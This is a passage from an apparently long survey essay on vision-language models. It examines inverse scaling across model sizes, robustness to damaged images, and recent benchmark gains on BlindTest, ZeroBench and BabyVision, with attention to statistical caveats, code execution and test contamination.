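| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.3 | 2.3 | 14.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 15.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 2.4 | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 2.1 | 0.1 | 7.4 |

On MMBench, the largest model in each family loses the least accuracy on poor-quality images, though the differences are all below one point. Parameter count alone does little to predict which of two models from different families will handle such images better. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, loses less than InternVL3.5-14B.

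On MMMU-Pro, larger Qwen3-VL models lose more points when the pictures are damaged. This is partly because the largest model gains more from having the picture, 17 points compared with 7 for the smallest. Damage therefore can't lower the smallest model's score much, and that model did slightly better on average with damaged pictures. But the largest model also loses a larger share of its gain, about 12 percent. These results are inconclusive because each family has only two or three sizes and the largest Qwen3-VL model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

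Longer reasoning didn't protect the models either. On clean MMMU-Pro pictures, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 50.0 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the ordinary version. On strongly enlarged pictures, the reasoning version scored about 27 percent and the ordinary version about 26, so the advantage almost disappeared.

### Questions that only the smaller model answers

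Inverse scaling means a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same task. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results appeared in 2023, collected text-only tasks on which larger language models did worse. Researchers later tested a wider range of model sizes and found that performance on many of these tasks falls and then recovers as models grow.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in VLMs. It tested 19 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families, with 1 to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks, with clean pictures and instructions to give only the answer. The researchers divided the benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or recognising landmarks, and compared every pair of model sizes within each family.

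One subtask, Jigsaw, shows a picture with a missing corner and asks which of two pieces fits. It comes from BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Qwen3-VL-4B got 84 percent right and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B got 60 percent. Their results on the 150 items overlap as follows:

| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B right | 81 | 45 | 126 |
| 4B wrong | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

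The researchers count the items that only the smaller model solves and subtract those that only the larger one solves:

net lead = 45 − 9 = 36 items

The smaller model solves 45 of the 60 items that the larger one fails, so most of those items are not too hard for the whole model family. The larger model solves only 9 items that the smaller one fails, which puts it 36 items behind, or 24 percentage points on the 150 items. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 54 items, the smaller one would solve 45 or more about four times in 10 million.

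The difference is real, but it isn't simply an effect of size. In order of size from 2B to 235B, the six Qwen3-VL models score 64.7, 84.0, 71.3, 60.0, 62.0 and 70.7 percent on Jigsaw. The 4B model scores highest, and because the survey compares every pair, this one unusually high score produces four separate examples of inverse scaling. In one of those pairs, the 30B-A3B model is smaller than the 4B model if size is measured by parameters used per token.

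### How common is inverse scaling?

Saxena and colleagues count a comparison as inverse scaling if the subtask has at least 20 questions and the smaller model has a net lead of at least 5. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons. The larger model was ahead in 74.8 percent of comparisons, and in 5,000 of them it led by at least 5.

Cases become rarer when the difference in size is larger:

| Pairs of models | Comparisons | Cases | Share |
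|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in a family | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% |
| Larger model has at least twice the parameters | 9,768 | 326 | 3.3% |
| Larger model uses at least twice the parameters per token | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% |
| Smallest model against largest | 666 | 9 | 1.4% |

The last row leaves out Molmo 2, which has only two sizes. Of the nine cases, four are in Qwen3-VL, five in Gemma 3, and none in InternVL3.5. In Qwen3-VL, the 2B model beats the 235B model by a net 19 items on questions about driving scenes. On one of these questions, the 235B model mislabels red traffic lights as yellow.

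With so many comparisons, some small leads will arise by chance. Individually, 133 of the 375 cases pass the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers then applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of accepted results. Correcting for only the 375 cases leaves 54. But the researchers had already picked those cases for their large leads, so it is fairer to correct for all 10,434 comparisons, which leaves 16. After the same correction, the larger model wins in 2,478 comparisons.

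Small leads are also hard to reproduce. The researchers reran six of the strongest cases on different computers, with the same questions and settings. The net lead of 36 on Jigsaw fell to 25, while a lead on another subtask rose from 29 to 37. If the same test can vary by 11 items, a lead of 5 to 7 is weak evidence, and about half of the cases (183 of 375) are in that range. All six leads stayed positive, even when the researchers changed the order of the answer options. However, reversing the order cut the lead between Qwen3-VL-4B and the 32B model on Jigsaw from 30 to 9.

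Results on very small subtasks can be misleading too. Saxena and colleagues report that InternVL3.5's accuracy on the mechanics of materials falls from 62.1 percent at 38B to 27.6 percent at 241B, which they give as an example of uneven progress. That subtask has only 29 questions. Another part of the benchmark has 364 questions on the same subject, and no pair of InternVL3.5 models meets the threshold for inverse scaling there.

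Two evaluations can rank the same two model sizes differently, even on a whole benchmark. In Qwen's own technical report, the 8B model scores higher than the 32B on BLINK, at 69.1 percent to 67.3 percent. In this survey, the 32B scores higher, at 66.7 percent to 65.9 percent.

### When the smaller model is only guessing

Thirteen subtasks show inverse scaling in at least three of the four families, which suggests that something about these tasks is hard for larger models. The number falls to four if only cases with a net lead of at least 10 are counted, and to none if the threshold is 20. Multi-view Reasoning is the only subtask that shows inverse scaling in all four families. In it, the model is given two frames from a video and has to determine whether the camera is moving left or right.

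The smaller models that win at this are mostly no better than a coin toss. The table gives accuracy in some of the strongest cases, from the repeat runs with the original order of options:

| Subtask | Models | Guessing | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B | 50% | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Jigsaw | Molmo 2 4B and 8B | 50% | 80.0% | 58.7% |
| Multi-view Reasoning | Qwen3-VL 2B and 32B | 50% | 51.9% | 24.1% |
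| Forensic Detection | InternVL3.5 2B and 30B-A3B | 25% | 23.5% | 2.3% |

On Jigsaw, the smaller models do much better than the larger ones. On Multi-view Reasoning, where guessing would score about 50 percent, Qwen3-VL-2B scores close to that and the 32B model scores 24 percent. Because the 32B model does so much worse than guessing, it must be responding to something in the pictures, or in the pattern of answers, and drawing the wrong conclusion. In one example, both models compare the position of a thermos flask in the two frames and then choose opposite directions.

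Results are similar on Forensic Detection, where the task is to pick the one real photograph out of four pictures. The 2B model is close to chance, and the 30B-A3B model almost never picks the right picture. This could mean that the larger model has learned a consistent but wrong criterion for what a real photograph looks like. The fault is serious, but the larger model hasn't lost an ability that the smaller one has.

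On the 133 Multi-view Reasoning questions, Molmo 2's 4B model alone is right on 73, and its 8B model alone on 58. Each question has two options, so the models give opposite answers to 131 of them. The simplest explanation is that one model nearly always answers "left" and the other nearly always answers "right". The 4B model's lead would then show only which direction is more often correct in the test, and the subtask's appearance in all four families would be weaker evidence than it seems.

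Faulty questions explain only some of the cases where the smaller model was right and the larger one was wrong. Three of the researchers checked 127 of these cases. They judged that the larger model had made a real mistake in 84.3 percent of them, and that the official answers in the rest were wrong or ambiguous.

### Letting the models reason first

In the main experiment, the models had to answer without explaining. The researchers then repeated all 375 cases with an instruction to think step by step. The smaller model kept a net lead of at least 5 in 96 cases, the larger model led by at least 5 in 101, and neither led by that much in the other 178. The smaller model's median net lead fell from 8 to zero. After the same correction for multiple tests across the 375 cases, 18 were significant, compared with 54 before.

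The larger models recovered 43.5 percent of the questions they had lost to a smaller one. But the smaller models' lead also shrank partly because they got worse in 251 of the 375 cases. Their accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 points, while that of the larger models rose by 5.2. The lead would probably have shrunk somewhat under any instruction, because the researchers had picked cases where it was large, and leads that are partly due to chance tend to be smaller on a second run. Rerunning all the cases with the original instruction would measure this effect.

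The number of cases that survived depended heavily on the type of task. On the test portion of the college-level MMMU, 8 of 105 survived and 41 reversed, while on BLINK 40 of 95 survived. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more with working out an answer than with extracting information from the picture. The surviving BLINK cases are therefore the better candidates for visual weaknesses.

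### Why a survey can't trace the cause

A model's name usually gives its number of parameters, but developers change other things between sizes. In Qwen3-VL, the 2B and 4B models have a vision encoder with 300 million parameters, and the larger models have one with 400 million. In InternVL3.5, the encoder has 300 million parameters in the 14B model and 5.5 billion in the 38B model. About 28 percent of the inverse-scaling cases compare models with different encoders.

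Gemma 3 allows a cleaner comparison, because all three sizes share one frozen encoder. On 71 school questions about basic economics, the 4B model beats the 27B by 39.4 points. The smaller model gets 31 questions right that the larger one misses, and the larger one gets three right that the smaller one misses. The encoder can't explain that difference, but the larger language model, its training data or its instruction tuning could. Contamination could also distort comparisons of size, because a larger model may have seen or memorised more of the benchmark questions, which would hide some of its weaknesses.

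None of the three surveys tests a language model before its visual training, so they can't show whether Gemma 3 inherited its decline on economics questions. The text-only results from the Inverse Scaling Prize show only that inheritance is plausible. Contrastive models such as CLIP usually have no earlier single-modality model to compare them with, because their two encoders learn together from captioned images.

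*On the Limits of Scale* also measures accuracy on ordinary questions, so a larger model that does worse isn't necessarily more brittle. The researchers changed the order of the options in six cases but didn't test other wordings.

Some of the missing comparisons would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the two video frames in words, such as "a flask on a table is further to the right in the second frame", and ask which way the camera moved. If Qwen3-VL-32B's text-only backbone gives the wrong direction as often as the VLM does, the mistake probably comes from the language model. If the backbone answers correctly, the mistake arises when the model has to work from images.

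## The newest systems on visual tests that earlier models failed

The surveys leave out the most capable systems, most of which are closed. These systems are the best argument that progress removes visual weaknesses, because the newest ones do well on some tests designed to make VLMs fail. On one such test, the top score rose from 50 to 90 percent within a year, and adults score 94 percent.

### Crossed lines and crowded menus

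*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) presents BlindTest, a set of simple questions about drawings of simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, or which letter of a word has a red ring around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four commercial models in the main comparison, averaging 77.84 percent. GPT-4o averaged 50.23 percent, and guessing would give 24 percent. The researchers assumed that people would score 100 percent.

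BLINK, the source of the jigsaw puzzles in the last section, uses photographs to test judgements that people make at a glance. Its other tasks include judging the depth of points in a picture and deciding which of two points has the darker surface (*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, 2024). People score 95.7 percent on BLINK, while the two Qwen3-VL models from the last section score 66 to 69 percent.

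ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions, is much harder. One question asks for the total cost of ordering one of everything on a menu photographed from an awkward position. Another requires counting the dumbbells in a picture, finding the combined weight of some of them, doing the same for the kettlebells, and adding all the results together. When the test appeared in early 2025, none of the 20 models tested answered any question correctly on the first attempt. With five attempts at each question, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved seven at least once, the most of any model.

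*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 questions that depend on visual skills children develop early. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to say which item goes in which bin. In others, it has to count the blocks in a stack or find the one shape that differs from its neighbours. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest among the models, with 49.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. Children took a 20-question version. On that version, Gemini scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below six-year-olds, and most of the other leading models scored well below three-year-olds.

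Later in 2026, Moonshot AI published much higher scores on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. Its own model, Kimi K3, scored 85.7 percent on BabyVision, and a competing model listed there scored 90.5 percent. The table below compares the highest scores from that page with the best scores at launch.

| Test | People | Best at launch | Best in Moonshot's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | 100% (assumed) | 77.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – |
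| ZeroBench, five attempts | – | 7%, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 23%, or 46% with Python |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90.5% with Python |

On BabyVision, the best model's error rate fell from 50.3 to 9.5 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for adults. ZeroBench is far from solved. A model that solves 23 of 100 questions at least once in five attempts could have an average accuracy as low as 4.6 percent.

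Other kinds of visual work have improved quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) includes launch results for ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or icon in a screenshot of professional software. Without tools, Astra scored 92.7 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9, so the error rate fell by about two thirds. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect transcription. If these weaknesses were built into the way VLMs combine images and text, we wouldn't expect one generation to reduce them this much.

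### Who ran the tests

Almost all of the latest figures come from model developers. The first BabyVision scores come from the test's designers, who include employees of Alibaba, Moonshot AI and StepFun, and all three companies had models in the comparison. There is no sign that this helped them, since a Google model scored highest and Moonshot's small KimiVL-A3B came last. But Moonshot later reported its own model's success on this test, which its staff had helped write, so an independent run would be valuable.

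Leaderboards that collect scores from elsewhere are a poor substitute. LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page ranked Kimi K2.6 first of four models in mid-2026, with 68.5 percent, but it doesn't state whether the model could run code. Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* gives a combined score for three tests. In May 2026, people scored 98.3, GPT-5.2 scored 61.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.4. The gap between people and models is much bigger than in Moonshot's table, but the models are older, two of the three tests are different, and the site doesn't name who ran the tests.

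Roboflow's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports an outside test of a current system. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, gives every model the same real-world samples in five visual tasks. In October 2026, Astra ranked second of 63 models with a score of 83.4 percent. There is no human score for comparison, and the samples represent ordinary work, so this result can't confirm that Astra has overcome the weaknesses that BlindTest or BabyVision exposed.

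OpenAI's launch tables for Astra don't include BlindTest, BLINK, ZeroBench or BabyVision, and neither does the list of evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The card's multimodal chapter covers charts, computer-aided design, operating a computer and documents. It makes sense for companies to measure the work their customers do, but the BlindTest scores above are for models from 2024 and aren't evidence of what Astra or Fable 5.1 can't do.

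### Letting the model write code

When BabyVision launched, Chen and colleagues gave the models a picture and a question and set reasoning to its maximum. The later models in Moonshot's table could also write and run Python programs, and the table has no BabyVision scores without Python. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 49.7 to 90.5 percent came from better vision.

Five models in the table scored between 17 and 23 percent on ZeroBench without Python and between 34 and 46 percent with it, roughly doubling each score. The same models gained only 2 to 5 points from Python on MMMU-Pro, the college-level test. The top ZeroBench score has risen 39 points since early 2025, with about 16 points coming from changes in the models and 23 from running code. This split is rough because newer models are also better programmers, and the early 2025 models might have gained much less from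 the same tool.

A program can enlarge the corner of a picture or count every pixel of a certain colour. The announcement of an earlier Moonshot model on Kimi's website shows the model solving an image puzzle by computing the shortest path and drawing it. This approach would help a lot with BabyVision's mazes, which Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 30 percent of the time and adults 95 percent. Once a program has separated the walls from the corridors, it can check every route without mixing them up at crossings, though the neural network may be no better at following a line than before.

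Using code to solve a maze makes little difference to someone who only needs the solution, but it matters for predicting how the system will do on other pictures. A program that finds walls by looking for black pixels could fail on a photograph of the same maze with a shadow across it, even though a person would hardly notice the shadow. Code could replace one kind of brittleness with another. Comparing scores on clean and shadowed mazes, with and without Python, would test this.

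Drawing the answer was much less useful than computing it. Chen and colleagues suspected that putting everything into words limited the models, since people often solve such puzzles by tracing a path with a finger. They adapted 280 of the questions and tested three models that generate images. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, got 18.3 percent right, and none of the three solved any of the mazes.

Scores without tools may become harder to get. Meta's *Meet Muse Spark 1.3* describes visual reasoning that "runs through a real execution environment" as a feature of the model. If developers train models to depend on running code, testing a model with code execution off would make it look worse at vision than it is in use, while leaving code execution on would hide what the network can do by itself.

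### Would the gains survive new pictures?

A model can also score high on a public test because it was trained on the test's questions or similar ones. ZeroBench's website leaves out the answers to its sample questions so that models won't memorise them, but the public dataset has a field for the answer. BabyVision's questions are also public, and its designers made 1,400 training examples in much the same way as the test, which suggests that a developer could easily do the same. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because it couldn't rule out contamination.

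The best check is to alter the items and test again. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did some of this from the start. One of their tasks is to count between five and nine overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo, and they repeated it with pentagons:

| Model | Circles | Pentagons | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 20.2% | −21.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.3% | 24.2% | +3.9 |
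| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29.8% | 1.9% | −27.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 77.7% | +11.2 |

Guessing gives 20 percent on both versions, so GPT-4o did better than guessing on circles but not on pentagons. Its advantage on circles may have depended on the familiar logo. Claude 3 Sonnet did far worse than guessing on pentagons, but its successor did better on pentagons than on circles. In this case the large drop disappeared with the new model, though Anthropic hasn't explained what it changed between the two.

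When the same researchers moved the shapes apart, several models reached nearly 100 percent accuracy. These models could count, but they had trouble with shapes that touch or overlap, which a test with only well-spaced shapes would not have revealed. Because a program draws BlindTest's pictures, anyone could generate thousands of new ones with different shapes and spacing to test a current system.

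*HallusionBench* (2023) has 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and famous optical illusions, arranged in control pairs. Some pairs match an original picture with an edited one. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, the yes-or-no questions come in true and false variants so that a model can be checked for consistency. A model that answers from memory of a well-known chart, instead of from the one shown, will be right about the original and wrong about the edited copy.

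The early-2025 models described earlier answered every question about ordinary chickens and logos correctly, but fell to 17 percent on the altered versions. Moonshot's table has no rebuilt or private version of BabyVision or ZeroBench, so it doesn't show how much of K3's gain would carry over to new pictures. It does include PerceptionBench, where the same five models score between 47 and 60 percent. Their near-human results on BabyVision therefore don't extend to every visual test, though differences in difficulty and in access to code may explain some of the gap.

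Harder successor tests don't answer the question either. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), which followed BLINK with more demanding pictures, reports that models still tend to stop at a superficial look and that reasoning models depend on seeing the picture correctly at first glance. But a lower score on a harder test could mean that the model had memorized the old test, or just that the new questions are harder. To measure any drop due to memorization, researchers need new items that they have tested on people and found to be as difficult as the old ones.

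### What a solved test leaves open

If an independent group confirmed the BabyVision scores on new pictures and without Python, we would know that the weakness has gone, but not whether images or scale removed it. The developer may have changed the model's size, its training images and text, the length of its reasoning and the resolution of its pictures between the old system and the new one. We can't tell from one difference in scores how much each change contributed.

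Model size alone seems to make only a modest difference on BabyVision. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, in versions that reason before answering. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 14.6 percent, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 22.2 percent. LLM Stats lists a score of 44.6 percent for the newer Qwen3.5-27B, about twice that of the largest Qwen3-VL, with about a ninth as many parameters. The site doesn't state the test settings, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, something other than size accounts for the increase.

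Longer reasoning doesn't explain much by itself either. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering scored only 2.7 points higher than the ordinary version of the same size. On BlindTest, two models that reason at length did no better than the standard ones. These are older models, and reasoning may help more once a model can also crop the picture and look again.

Developers mention other changes, usually without measuring their effect. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and also describes "targeted training for professional environments". Roboflow's *Claude Opus 4.7 vs GPT-5.5* notes that Opus 4.7 accepts images of about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the resolution earlier Claude models accepted. The higher resolution could make a previously misread label readable without any improvement in the language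 model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's training data only as a proprietary mix of public information, other datasets and synthetic data.

Moonshot is more open about size, and its Kimi K3 announcement lists 2.8 trillion parameters and describes the model's vision as native. But one model size can't show how performance changes with scale, and a native model has no separate text-only backbone to compare it with. Moonshot claimed for its earlier K2.5 that joint training on images and text at sufficient scale eliminates the trade-off between the two abilities, as people who think scaling removes these weaknesses would predict. Testing that claim would require an otherwise identical text-only model, which no developer of a leading system has released.

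Solving BabyVision would show that developers had fixed something in the encoder or in its connection to the language model, but not that training on images had ended the language model's dependence on word patterns. Bender and Koller's argument would lead us to hope for that second improvement, but researchers would have to test the same system on reworded text to detect it.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple classifiers for BlindTest tasks on the output of the vision encoders in two small open models. The classifiers could tell whether circles overlapped and how often lines crossed with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. The encoders had therefore captured the necessary detail, but the language models failed to turn it into the right answer. Although the classifiers had the advantage of training on the task, the result suggests that training models to use visual information could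 fix some of these failures without a bigger encoder or many more images.

### What a remaining failure leaves open

When BabyVision appeared, the best model counted three-dimensional blocks correctly 20.5 percent of the time, while adults made no errors. This result does not show amplification, because nobody has tested the backbones on blocks. A researcher could describe the stack as a grid of heights and ask the language model for the total. If it answers correctly but the VLM fails with the picture, the VLM has a text-image gap. If both fail, the VLM may have inherited trouble with spatial arithmetic. Larger models also show little sign of doing worse on BabyVision as a whole. Qwen3-VL scores mostly rise with size, apart from a dip of 1.5 points, or about six questions, between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

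New tests also make models look bad by design. ZeroBench cut its 140 candidate questions to 100, partly by removing ones that models could solve, so those models were almost guaranteed to score zero. A new model that was no better would probably still get a few questions right, because the questions were filtered using other models. If researchers replace each test with a harder one as soon as models improve, the latest test will always show a large gap between models and people, however fast the models are improving.

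Multi-step questions can make a weakness look worse too. ZeroBench breaks its questions into an average of 3.4 smaller ones, such as how many items are in each column of a menu. The best model at launch got about 24 percent of these right. If a full question takes 3.4 independent steps, a model with that accuracy per step would solve fewer than 1 percent of the full questions. At 65 percent per step, it would solve about 23 percent. A steady improvement in reading details could therefore look like years of scores near zero followed by a sudden jump.
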